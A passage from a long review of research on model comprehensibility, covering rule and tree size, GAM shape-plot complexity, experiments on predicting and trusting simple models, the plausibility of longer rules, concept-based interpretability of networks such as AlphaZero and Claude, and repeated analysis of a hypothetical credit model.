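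Even among models in the same notation, total size can be a misleading measure of comprehensibility. Piltaver and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few long rules were harder to understand than many short rules of the same total size.

### Tables, trees and lists of rules

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, tested how a model's size and notation affect comprehension, using students with no experience of such models. A decision table sets out combinations of conditions in a grid, with an outcome for each. According to Piltaver and colleagues' summary, the students answered questions faster, more accurately and more confidently with tables than with trees or rules. Larger models made them slower, less accurate and less confident. Checking a general statement against a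 model was also considerably harder than classifying a single case.

This is good evidence that size matters, but Fürnkranz and colleagues note that the study does not report whether the students knew anything about the subject of the models. A large model may be difficult mainly for people who can't connect its conditions to anything they know. A survey by Allahyari and Lavesson, also from 2011, supports this reservation. They asked 100 students to compare models in pairs. The students judged the larger models more comprehensible for data on labour agreements, a subject they were expected to know, but preferred the smaller ones for data on fitting contact lenses. The survey recorded only opinions and did not test whether the students could use the larger models better.

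Piltaver and colleagues designed a survey to separate some of these factors. They used a dataset about animals, a subject almost everyone knows something about, and varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each node and the depth of the branch needed for each answer. Respondents classify an animal, say which attributes would have to change to put it in another class, check a general statement against the tree, and look for a property that is unusual in its class. The survey records time and correctness for each task, and respondents give their opinion of the trees only after finishing the tasks. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (Piltaver, 2016) reports the full empirical study that followed, which, according to Fürnkranz and colleagues, found a clear relationship between a tree's complexity and its interpretability. Piltaver still warns that an algorithm that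 simply minimises complexity may produce models that are neither accurate nor comprehensible.

### What longer explanations cost

Narayanan and colleagues measured more finely how much length hinders readers. Their participants read about imaginary aliens, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew. A system recommended meals to an alien in one version and medicines in the other. The screen showed the alien's situation, a set of rules describing its preferences or treatments, and a recommendation. Participants had to decide whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The experimenters wrote the rules themselves so they could change one feature at a time.

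The researchers recruited 600 people on Mechanical Turk, 100 for each of six experiments, and kept the 452 who did well enough on practice questions. The rule sets had 2, 6 or 10 lines. Some also introduced new concepts, for instance by defining "windy" as "coughing or checking the news" and using "windy" in a later rule. The table gives the estimated change in the time people took to reach a correct answer.

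| Change to the explanation | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 s | +3.3 s |
| One more term in the recommendation part of a rule | +1.3 s | +1.7 s |
| One more new concept | +8.4 s | +4.6 s |
| Concepts written out in place instead of defined | −15.3 s | −11.8 s |
| One more repetition of an input condition | +2.4 s | +2.1 s |

After correcting for the number of tests, all the effects are statistically significant except those of extra terms, and of repetition in the medicine version. Going from 2 lines to 10 slowed people by about half a minute, and they rated the longer explanations lower.

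Accuracy changed much less. In the medicine version, it fell with the number of lines and, oddly, rose with the number of new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that people told to put accuracy before speed will slow down on a hard explanation instead of getting it wrong, and that some kinds of difficulty may even make them more careful. The filter on practice questions had also removed many of the people most likely to make mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that longer explanations take people more time, but it provides little evidence about whether a hurried or less able reader would make mistakes.

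The experimenters expected people to work faster when a new concept had its own definition than when the same words were written out inside a longer rule, but people were slower. A definition adds a line that the reader has to find and remember while applying the rule that uses it. "Windy" is also an arbitrary label for coughing or checking the news, whereas readers already know what "parent" means. I would not take the result as evidence against definitions in general, but it does mean that shortening each rule can make the whole explanation slower to use.

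All of this concerns checking one recommendation with the rules in view, which is easier than predicting the model's output and much easier than describing what the rules do in general.

### Counting kinks in a curve

A GAM has no rules to count, but its shape functions can be smooth or jagged. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, looked for a measure that predicts how much effort a curve takes to read. They fitted three types of GAM to 20 real datasets, selected 144 of the resulting plots and removed the labels that showed what each was about. Of the 83 people they recruited, 57 passed a short test of graph reading. These participants read values off some plots and then rated how much mental effort other plots required, from 1 to 9.

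The best predictor was the number of kinks, meaning points where the curve stops rising and starts to fall or the reverse. Kruschel and colleagues propose this formula:

predicted effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

The predicted effort is about 2.7 for a curve with one kink and about 3.2 for a curve with two, but going from eleven kinks to twelve adds only 0.1. For one input in the data, the three GAMs' curves had 4, 6 and 50 kinks, with predicted efforts of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1.

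The formula explains 86.4% of the variance in the ratings, or 73.2% without the logarithm. Both figures are for ratings averaged over at least a dozen people per plot, which removes most of the disagreement between individuals. When participants chose which of two plots took more effort, the formula matched their choice 75% of the time, contradicted it 16% of the time and was inconclusive in the remaining cases. A rival measure, the number of stretches between trend reversals, did almost as well on the ratings (85.7%), so it may not matter much that the formula uses kinks.

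The ratings are self-reported effort, and people's ratings can be a poor guide to what they have understood, as they were in the PatchLens trial. Kruschel and colleagues mention a preliminary analysis in which more people misread values from plots with higher predicted effort. That is more useful evidence than the ratings, but it still concerns reading one unlabelled curve. A doctor using a GAM has to combine several curves, and she may find a kink at age 65 easy to remember if she knows what causes it.

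### Do people notice a small model's mistakes?

These experiments tested whether people could follow a model. People who use a model to make decisions must also know when to ignore it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested both abilities in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk.

The participants estimated the prices of flats in New York using a linear formula. Some saw a formula with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others saw one with eight. In each case, half the participants saw the coefficients and half saw only the inputs and the prediction. The experimenters chose ordinary flats on which both formulas gave the same rounded price, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

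A small model with a visible formula was easier for people to simulate in two experiments. In the first, 1,250 people studied ten flats and were then tested on twelve more. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The people who saw the two-input formula with its coefficients guessed its predictions most accurately (p < 0.001). The second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices scaled down to a tenth, had the same result.

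People who saw the eight-input formula with its coefficients made the worst guesses of all about its output, worse even than people who had seen only its outputs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned the analysis that showed this, but the result appeared in both experiments. One likely reason is that few people will work through eight multiplications for each flat, and a rough attempt may be further from the formula's answer than a guess based on similar flats.

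Being able to predict the small model did not help people use it better. On ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-input black box followed theirs, although everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model.

More worryingly, in the first two experiments, people who saw the coefficients corrected one of the model's mistakes less than people who did not (p = 0.003 and p < 0.001). Both formulas added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so they priced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. For a flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not clearly differ in how far they departed from the model's price, perhaps because the flat was not unusual enough.

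The third experiment, with 1,000 people, did not reproduce the effect. Its participants had priced every flat themselves before they saw the model, which may have made them look at the rooms more carefully. In the fourth, 800 people used only the two-input formula. The effect returned for two odd flats, but a message warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual largely removed it.

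Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the visible coefficients overloaded people with information, so that they failed to notice that the flat was unusual. The warning supports the claim that people missed this, because it helped where they had failed to notice something. It is weaker evidence that overload was the cause, because it would have helped anyone who had overlooked the rooms for any reason. Two coefficients are also not much information. A sensible-looking formula might also discourage people from checking whether it makes sense for the flat in front of them.

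The experimenters did find mistakes with the help of the coefficients. They designed the odd flats by reading the formula and seeing that it placed too much value on bathrooms. A small visible model may well help an analyst who is looking for the model's weak points, yet mislead someone who is paid $2.50 to price a dozen flats.

### Why longer rules can be more convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues use "plausibility" to mean how likely a user is to accept a model as an explanation. A model that always predicts the most common outcome is as easy to apply as a model can be, but hardly anyone would find it a satisfying explanation.

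Fürnkranz and colleagues began to doubt short rules after comparing rules learned from a standard dataset of mushrooms. One learning method found the rule that a mushroom with a foul smell is poisonous, which correctly covers 2,160 mushrooms. A variant of the method found a rule with five conditions for a poisonous mushroom: a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk. That rule covers 2,192 mushrooms, also without error. Fürnkranz and colleagues thought the longer rules looked more convincing because they read like a description of a poisonous mushroom. Igor Kononenko had reported in 1993 that doctors rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred a model that showed the weight of every attribute.

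To test the idea, Fürnkranz and colleagues collected 1,002 judgments on 158 pairs of rules from online workers. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule of similar generality, and participants said which seemed more plausible. The rules concerned traffic accidents, the quality of life in cities, film ratings and mushrooms. The correlation between length and plausibility (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1) was 0.37 for mushrooms, 0.20 for cities, and close to zero for traffic accidents and films. People did not clearly prefer the shorter rules in any domain.

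The mushroom figure comes from 250 judgments of only ten pairs of rules, and the analysis treats each judgment as a separate data point. A few pairs in which the longer rule happened to mention more convincing properties could produce much of the correlation.

Fürnkranz and colleagues look for possible causes in the psychology of judgment, including the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this fallacy with a description of Linda, a philosophy graduate concerned with social justice. Asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% of participants chose the second. The second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the error to representativeness, meaning that people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles their picture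 of the category. A rule with five conditions may likewise match people's picture of a poisonous mushroom better than a rule with one.

The analogy is imperfect because adding a detail to a claim about Linda can only make the claim less probable, while adding a condition to the "if" part of a rule can make its conclusion more probable. A mushroom with a white veil and closely spaced gills may well be more likely to be poisonous than one with only a white veil. Participants did not know how reliable each rule was, so someone who preferred the longer one was not necessarily making a mistake.

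Another possible explanation is that people misread the word "and". In "He invited friends and colleagues", the guests can include people who were only one or the other, and someone who reads a rule this way will think that extra conditions make it cover more cases. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with people who had passed test questions on the logical meaning of "and". The correlation disappeared for cities (−0.03) but fell only to 0.28 for mushrooms. The test questions also excluded far more people than before (44% instead of 13% for mushrooms), so the two groups may have differed in care or ability as well as in how they read "and".

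A third possible cause is insensitivity to sample size. Adding conditions to a rule tends to make it more accurate on the training data, but it then covers fewer cases. In another experiment on film ratings, Fürnkranz and colleagues told participants how many films each rule covered and what percentage it got right. The percentage influenced their judgments (τ = 0.24), but the number of films did not. In one pair, the shorter rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the longer rule for 29 of 55 (53%). The second percentage is much less reliable, but a reader who compares only the percentages will prefer the longer rule.

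A designer who shortens a model to make it easier to use therefore cannot assume that users will also find it more believable. However, these findings do not show that people can apply long rules better.

### A transparent tree with a thousand nodes

If size affects comprehensibility, then being able to inspect a model is not enough to understand it. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehensibility. In their view, a person or program must also reason about what the model reveals, which takes knowledge of both the technique and the subject. They mention a study in which people who looked at a decision tree tended to pick the input tested at the top as the most important. An input that the tree tests in many places further down may matter more.

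A pneumonia decision tree with about a thousand nodes has roughly 500 tests and 500 endpoints. If the tree is evenly balanced, no patient has to go through more than nine tests, so a nurse could classify someone in a minute or two without making a mistake. The tree is quite comprehensible if she only needs to apply it to new cases with it in front of her. But if she wants to know which patients it classifies as high-risk, and half the endpoints are high-risk, the full answer is 250 rules with up to nine conditions each, or some 2,200 conditions. She could not remember them all, and she could not apply the tree from memory either.

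Sokol and Vogt's remedy is to extract a small piece of the tree. Two endpoints that share a final test differ only in the answer to that test, so a program can report that a patient is high-risk but would have been low-risk with a breathing rate below 30. A program could also find every place in the tree where the predicted risk falls as age rises, which would take an analyst days. Such answers are short, and true of the model because they come directly from it, but they are partial. The statement about breathing rate holds for that patient with everything else unchanged, and the nurse may be wrong if she applies it to the next patient.

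The thousand-node tree supports the claim that transparency is not enough to make a model understandable. Whether transparency is necessary depends on what one wants to understand. Nobody can follow a model's calculation without access to its parts. But the dancers who used CoMo learned how it would respond without seeing inside it, and the people who had only watched the eight-input price formula predicted its output better than those who could read its coefficients.

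## Must a model use concepts that people already have?

Most people could predict how a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters would sort social media posts into political and non-political ones, because they know what a political post is, even if they know nothing about the model's calculations. A program that ranks the same posts by their proportion of commas takes only a line or two of code, but few people would guess from the ranking that it was based on commas. So the familiarity of a model's concepts may matter more than its size for predicting what it does. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) develop this idea into a theory in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. They claim that people can accurately predict an algorithm if and only if its concept comes readily to mind, the concept holds together as one idea, and the algorithm applies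 it as they would themselves.

### How people come to predict an algorithm

The theory is based on an account of mental models that goes back to Philip Johnson-Laird and Donald Norman in the 1980s. In this account, a person facing an unfamiliar system recognises the signals it gives, represents them as a working idea of what the system does, and applies that idea to predict what it will do next. The cycle repeats when the system's response gives the person something new to recognise. Prediction fails if any stage fails, so Popowski and colleagues derive one condition from each stage.

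A person can recognise what an algorithm is doing only if the concept it uses occurs to her easily. Popowski and colleagues call such a concept available, a term they take from Tversky and Kahneman. For ranking a feed, the number of likes is an available concept because every post displays it, but the number of bananas each author ate that day is not. Availability also depends on the person. An ornithologist could predict the output of a program that separates American crows from common ravens, but most people could not, because they cannot tell the two birds apart.

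To represent what she has noticed, an analyst must be able to hold it in mind as a single idea, a condition called compactness. This relies on the same chunking that lets people read CIAFBINSA as three items (CIA, FBI, NSA). Upvotes minus downvotes is compact, and so is a mixture of likes, views and reposts for the many people who think of it as "engagement". A program that flags ten dog breeds with nothing in common is not compact, and even a dog expert would have trouble working out the full list. Compactness is a property of the algorithm's behaviour, so a network with millions of weights can be compact and a short formula may not be.

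When an analyst applies a concept, her results have to agree with the algorithm's. Popowski and colleagues call this alignment, which here doesn't mean that an AI system shares human values. If a program for telling cats from dogs often gets them wrong, someone who knows what it is meant to do will still mispredict its answers. The same happens with a toxicity filter if the people who labelled its training data understood toxicity differently from the analyst.

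### Guessing what ranked a feed

Popowski and colleagues registered their hypothesis in advance and tested it on 1,250 people in the United States. They built 25 ways of ranking political posts from Twitter/X and assigned about 50 people to each. Participants saw a feed with six posts that their ranking placed near the top and six that it placed near the bottom. They could ask for more posts, but nobody told them what the ranking was based on. They then practised on ten pairs of new posts, choosing which one the ranking would put higher and learning whether they were right. The test was thirty more pairs without feedback. Every pair contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, and guessing would get half right.

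The 25 rankings covered every combination of conditions met and failed. The accuracies in this table are not reported directly but follow from the coefficients of the published statistical model:

| Conditions met | Example of a ranking | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Most likes | 89% |
| All but availability | Highest share of commas in the punctuation | 58% |
| All but compactness | Likes minus 20 times reposts, divided by views | 53% |
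| All but alignment | Most likes, with some posts randomly swapped | 58% |
| None | A mixture of pronouns, word length and punctuation, with random swaps | 48% |

These estimates are for a typical participant, so they differ slightly from the raw averages of 85% for the five rankings that met all three conditions and 54% for the other twenty. The least predictable of the five reached 79.6%, well above the 61.6% for the most predictable of the twenty. In the statistical analysis, only the combination of all three conditions had a significant effect, so meeting two of them helped people little or not at all.

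The complexity of calculating a ranking did not determine whether people could predict it. The five predictable rankings included one by severe toxicity, which relied on a deep network, and one by writing quality, which relied on the language model GPT-4o. People could hardly predict the ranking by number of first-person pronouns, which is far simpler to calculate.

The choice of rankings deserves some suspicion, however. In an earlier preregistered version of the study, people predicted a ranking by likes divided by views significantly better than chance, although it was supposed to fail on compactness. Popowski and colleagues found that many participants had used other features that happened to correlate with the ratio. In a follow-up they used posts without these correlations, and accuracy fell. They then dropped the ratio from the main experiment, partly because a formula with two inputs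 was a borderline case. These changes are reasonable, but they picked the final rankings knowing which one had given an unexpected result.

The designers also used their own judgment to decide which conditions each ranking met. They suggest that a better way to measure availability is to show people a feed, ask them to list plausible rankings, and count how often the real one comes up. Without an independent measure like this, it is hard to tell how much of the result comes from the theory and how much from the designers' sense of what people would guess.

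### Testing the "if and only if"

The "if" half of the claim is nearly true by definition. If a person has recognised the right concept and can hold it in mind, and the algorithm is aligned with her, then she gets the same results as the algorithm when she applies the concept, so her predictions are correct. Popowski and colleagues also say that this result holds by construction. The part that could have turned out false is that people will find an available, compact concept after about a minute with a feed and ten practice questions.

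Participants often did not find the concept behind their ranking. Only 133 of the 1,250 described it closely or exactly, 125 of them in the five conditions that met all the criteria. Many others scored well with the wrong idea. In every pair used for the likes ranking, the post with more likes also had more reposts, replies and views, so someone who thought the feed was ranked by reposts would get a perfect score. The ranking by writing quality agreed 85% of the time with one that put the least toxic posts first. Some of the participants' 85% average score therefore comes from correlations in the posts rather than from understanding the concept.

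The "only if" half depends on whether anyone explains the rule. Participants who described their ranking exactly averaged 97.5% on the test, which suggests most people could apply a rule once they had it. Someone told that the feed was ranked by commas could presumably count them. The chemistry experiment by Muggleton and colleagues gives more direct evidence, since students who had failed to find the rule did much better after reading it. So a concept's availability is a condition for guessing an algorithm unaided. Popowski and colleagues allow that education or gossip among users can make a concept available, but if teaching counts, the condition excludes much less than it seems to.

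Prediction does not strictly require compactness either. Every post displayed its likes, reposts and views, so a participant with the formula and a calculator could have ordered every pair correctly. She would have simulated the algorithm without much sense of how it behaves. Compactness makes more sense as a requirement for what de Regt calls intelligibility.

Alignment is the hardest condition to do without, again largely by definition. Two of the four rankings that failed only on alignment were a predictable ranking with some posts swapped at random, and nobody could predict random swaps, however well they understood the ranking. The noise also made people give up correct ideas. One participant correctly thought at first that the feed separated news from opinion, but dropped the theory because the practice questions seemed to contradict it.

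### Prediction without understanding

One woman got 87% of her answers right by ranking the post with fewer words first, although her feed ranked posts by the ratio of likes, reposts and views. Two people whose feed ranked posts by first-person pronouns scored almost perfectly by placing posts that were 15 to 17 days old lower. All three predicted the algorithm well on these questions but were wrong about what it did, and their predictions would fail once length or age no longer correlated with the real criterion.

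A score on a prediction test measures only how well people predict the cases in that test. The same problem affects C(S, P), the measure from Muggleton and colleagues, whenever the new cases share an accidental pattern that readers can exploit. It helps to include cases where the likely wrong ideas and the real rule give different answers, as Popowski and colleagues did in their follow-up.

A person may understand how a model behaves but, like the dancers who used CoMo, know nothing about its mechanism. Someone who predicts the toxicity ranking by reading the posts has learned how the model behaves on clear cases, since every question compared two extremes. She does not know which words the network relies on or how it treats a quotation from an abusive message. Popowski and colleagues say that their theory would need extending to cover detecting errors, which often requires knowledge of the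 internals. Someone browsing for entertainment may only need to know that a feed favours engagement and pushes down inappropriate content, but someone who posts about recovering from self-harm may need to know exactly what the network classes as inappropriate.

### Neurons with several meanings

An analyst who looks inside a network finds that its parts do not match familiar concepts. A single neuron may respond to legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script, a combination that no one uses as a concept. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Knowing that it is active does not tell the analyst which of the three is in the input.

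The usual explanation is superposition. A network may need to represent more features than it has neurons, so it represents each feature as a pattern across several neurons, and the patterns overlap. Suppose two neurons represent three topics. Legal text sets them to (1, 0), Hebrew to (0, 1) and DNA to (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron responds to both legal text and DNA, so an analyst who watches only that neuron will confuse the two topics, although the values of both neurons together distinguish them. This works as long as the topics seldom occur together. A legal text in Hebrew would give (1, 1), which points in the same direction as DNA.

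(There is a rival explanation, on which the meanings are related after all. A neuron that starts with the letters "iy" might extend to "diy" and from there to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" at all.)

If superposition is right, the network may well have separate features for legal text, DNA and Hebrew, and the analyst's mistake was to look for them in single neurons. Researchers have therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find the directions in which a model's activity varies. Anthropic used this method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of them easier to name than the neurons. Polysemanticity therefore shows that neurons are a bad place to look for human concepts, but it doesn't show that the network lacks them.

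Chess gives some evidence for the stronger claim. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its strong play, accuracy dropped to between 50% and 65%. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper representations as alien. They may be, but the lower accuracy could also mean that the network had already combined the familiar concepts into a choice of move and no longer represented them separately.

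### New words for what machines represent

Analysts can try to avoid the mismatch by training a network to use concepts that people have already named. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, instead propose new words for the machine's concepts, on the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Their example is a neuron that OpenAI researchers named the "sentiment neuron" because its activity correlated with how positive or negative a text was. That name could lead people to assume that the neuron tracks sentiment as they understand it. A new word, such as "sentiment-M", would remind them that the neuron's concept probably differs from theirs in ways nobody has yet worked out.

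A good new word for a model's concept would also have the right level of detail. An exact account of AlphaZero's calculations would be too specific to reuse, while "AlphaZero doesn't mind losing pieces for a better position" is too vague to predict much. Words that last in ordinary language tend to fall between these extremes, and people can combine them with other words to say new things.

One objection to coining new words is that a long enough description in ordinary English would serve the same purpose. Hewitt and colleagues grant that such a description may exist for any concept, but they ask the reader to imagine having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". That is a good argument that new words are convenient, but they have conceded most of what the paper's title denies, because people can understand a concept that their existing words can describe. Convenience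 still matters, as the definition of "parent" showed in the programs for family relations. But "parent" was already a familiar idea, whereas a newly coined word starts out meaningless, like the codes on which students scored lower.

Hewitt and colleagues also admit that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. To understand it, a learner has to be within reach of it, in the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's sense of what learners can manage with help but not yet alone.

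They show how to add a word to a language model. The model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add an entry w to the vocabulary, with its own embedding E_w, and write prompts that contain it. For each prompt x they supply a preferred response y_c and a rejected response y_r. Training then changes only the new embedding:

choose E_w to minimise the average of L(x, y_c, y_r)

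The loss L is lower when the model favours the preferred response over the rejected one. Everything else in the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before when the prompt does not contain the new word w. Training gives w whatever meaning makes the preferred responses more likely.

In the "length" demonstration, the prompts asked Google's Gemma model to ensure that a response was between 400 and 600 words long, or between 600 and 1,000. Gemma never met these limits on the test instructions when the prompts used "ensure", but it met them much more often when the new word replaced "ensure". The prompts still stated the limits in plain English, so the new word seems to mean something like "really do keep to the following length", not a particular length.

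For the "diversity" demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on pairs of answers from a stronger model, where the preferred answer differed from the earlier ones. They then asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma mostly said 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly picked target. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. With the word, Gemma's guesses were much more varied and considerably more likely to include the target.

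Both words introduce a human idea to the model. They are useful evidence that a single new embedding can steer a model's behaviour, but the researchers knew what the words were for before training, so nobody learned a machine concept from them.

A third word, by contrast, came to stand for what Gemma rates as good, because Gemma scored its own responses and training favoured the ones it scored highest. When the prompt asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, the response was effusive. When it asked for one that was extremely "not good", Gemma refused to give a recipe on grounds of safety. The average scores were 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, a modest difference. This shows that Gemma gives refusals low marks, but Hewitt and colleagues explain that finding in ordinary English, and they did not test whether people who used the new word could predict Gemma's ratings any better.

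### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A better test is whether anyone can learn a concept that people do not already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became better than any human at chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero never trained on human games, so there was no particular reason to expect it to develop human concepts.

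Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a vector, a direction in the internal activity of AlphaZero's network. They search for these vectors with convex optimisation, a method for finding the best solution under given constraints. They keep only concepts that are novel, meaning they contain information missing from human games, and teachable, which they test by checking whether another AI system can learn them. For each remaining concept, they pick chess positions that show it clearly and pair them with AlphaZero's moves.

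Four grandmasters tried to solve positions of this kind and then studied AlphaZero's solutions. All four did better when they were tested again. According to Hewitt and colleagues, each had won a world championship title in classical or blitz chess, which made them exceptional even among grandmasters.

The improvement is evidence that people can learn from a machine's concepts, but not very strong evidence. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, the chance of all four improving would have been one in sixteen. Practice with unusual positions may also have helped them, whatever concept the positions illustrated. To rule this out, a larger study could give some players AlphaZero's solutions to positions chosen for a different concept, then test everyone on the same new positions.

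It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. They were shown moves, not rules, and a player can solve a position without being able to say what it has in common with the others. The grandmasters may have learned a concept as a skill without having a name for it, much as players in the noughts-and-crosses experiments made many correct moves in a strategy they could not describe. If so, well-chosen examples may matter more than new words for learning a machine's concept, and players could name the concept later, when they want to discuss it.

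Schut and colleagues discarded concepts they could not teach to another AI system, so we cannot tell from their result how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

### Which internal states have words?

Language models might seem more likely to use human concepts, since they learn from human writing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal states of Anthropic's Claude models that correspond to words the models could produce.

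At each layer, a language model represents its progress on a text as a long vector h. Gurnee and colleagues measure how a small change to this vector would affect the model's final layer, both at the current word and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Combining J with the model's output weights gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The scores show an analyst which words the current state makes the model more likely to produce at some point. The averaging picks out states that tend to lead to a word across many contexts, not just in the current sentence. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the J-lens, and the states that can be built from a small number of these word directions the J-space.

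Some of these words name intermediate steps toward an answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swaps like this produced the expected new answer for 70% of 50 questions with a hidden step. So in such cases, much of what the model calculates has an ordinary English name, and the named state affects the answer.

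Much else lies outside the J-space. It accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity at any layer, and the lists of words are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The features outside it are mainly low-level ones that deal with syntax and bookkeeping. (The share of variation is a poor guide to importance, however. In tests where Claude had to name something it had been told to think of, swapping the small part of a concept inside the J-space put the substitute among the five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, against 5% for the much larger part outside it.)

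Routine tasks can also bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so some part of the network was tracking the language in a way the J-lens could not detect. Similarly, Claude can break lines of text at about the right width without any number appearing in the J-lens, but numbers do appear when it is asked how long a line is.

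When the researchers completely suppressed the strongest J-space directions, accuracy fell to near zero on questions with a hidden step but barely changed on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions. An analyst who relied on the lists of words could follow some of the model's reasoning but might learn little about how it does classification, the task many lenders and hospitals want a model for.

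These results do not refute the case for new words, because the J-lens can find only states that match a word in the model's vocabulary. The word must also be a single token, the unit in which the model reads and writes, so the tool misses many concepts with longer names. A concept that nobody has named would appear as a loose cluster of familiar words or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may also fail to detect usable content in the early layers. Even when it returns a word, the model may not use the concept as people do. The swap with "ant" shows that the state for "spider" leads to the right number of legs, but an analyst would have to ask many more questions to find out whether it covers the same animals as the English word.

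## Why does understanding grow when a model is analysed again?

A trained model's parameters stay the same until someone retrains it, so if a second analysis finds more than the first, the difference usually comes from the analyst. She may have a new idea of what the model does overall, a test she hadn't thought of before, better words and tools, or a colleague who sees the model differently. Some of these reasons for greater understanding deserve more trust than others.

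### One credit model, studied three times

Suppose a lender uses a neural network to score loan applicants from 0 to 100. In a first study, an analyst varies one input at a time for a typical applicant. The score rises with income and falls with debt, so she concludes that the model gives higher scores to people who are careful with money. Applicants with no credit card score lower than applicants with two, which doesn't fit her conclusion, but she puts this down to noise in the training data.

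She studies the model again after a customer complains. He earns well and has never borrowed, yet the model gave him a low score. This time she looks at an input she had skipped, the number of years since the applicant's first loan, and finds that it matters more than income. She now thinks that the model favours people with a long record of repaying. The credit-card result is the same as before, but her revised view of the whole model helps her make sense of this part, because a card leaves a record.

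She also tests the new view on two made-up applicants without debts, who differ only in that one has repaid three loans and the other has never borrowed. If the model favoured careful people, they should score about the same. They score 71 and 44. She had no reason to try this pair in the first study, because she did not yet have the idea it tests.

For the third study, the analyst brings in a loan officer, who calls applicants like the customer "thin files", a trade term for people with little credit history. The analyst can now sort applicants by how much history they have. She also uses a new program that varies two inputs at once, and finds that income raises the scores of applicants with thick files but hardly affects those with thin ones. Her old method could not have shown this because the typical applicant she used had a thick file.

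Finally, the two women each write down which of twenty applicants with little credit history they expect the model to approve. They disagree about five, all of whom have worked for the same employer for over ten years. The analyst expected the model to reject them, while the officer, who would trust such people herself, expected it to approve them. The model approves four of the five. Long employment seems to make up for a thin credit history, which the analyst learned by comparing her mental model with the officer's.

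Reinterpreting the credit-card result is the least reliable of these four steps. It added no evidence, because only the analyst's interpretation of the numbers changed, and she could have fitted the same numbers just as easily to a wrong view of the whole model. The pair of invented applicants and the twenty predictions could both have shown her that she was wrong.

### Circles and coils

Scholars of texts call the movement between part and whole the hermeneutic circle. Razeghi (2026) explains in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* that a reader interprets a part in light of the whole she expects, and her revised sense of the whole then changes how she reads each part. The expression appears in lectures that the philologist August Boeckh gave in 1809, and Friedrich Schleiermacher developed the idea into a general account of understanding. Schleiermacher thought that understanding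 advances through this movement, though it may sound like circular reasoning.

Models differ from texts in two ways that limit the comparison. Schleiermacher also wanted readers to reconstruct what the author intended, but nobody wrote the credit network's rule, so no intention can settle which reading is right. However, an analyst can run the model on an untried case, which the reader of a poem cannot do.

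The physicist F. Tito Arecchi separates rereading that adds something from rereading that does not. In a "circle", as Arecchi (2018), in *Cognition and Reality*, uses the word, an interpreter brings a fixed set of meanings to a text and finds the same ones whenever she returns. He compares this to the booklet of replacement parts for a car, which lists everything and offers no new insight on a second reading. In a "coil", a provisional interpretation lets the reader notice further aspects of the text, which change her interpretation, so that she notices more the next time. His example is rereading a poem. (The names are confusing, because Schleiermacher's hermeneutic circle is closer to Arecchi's coil than to his circle.)

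Arecchi connects the contrast to Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data d:

P(h | d) = P(h) × P(d | h) / P(d)

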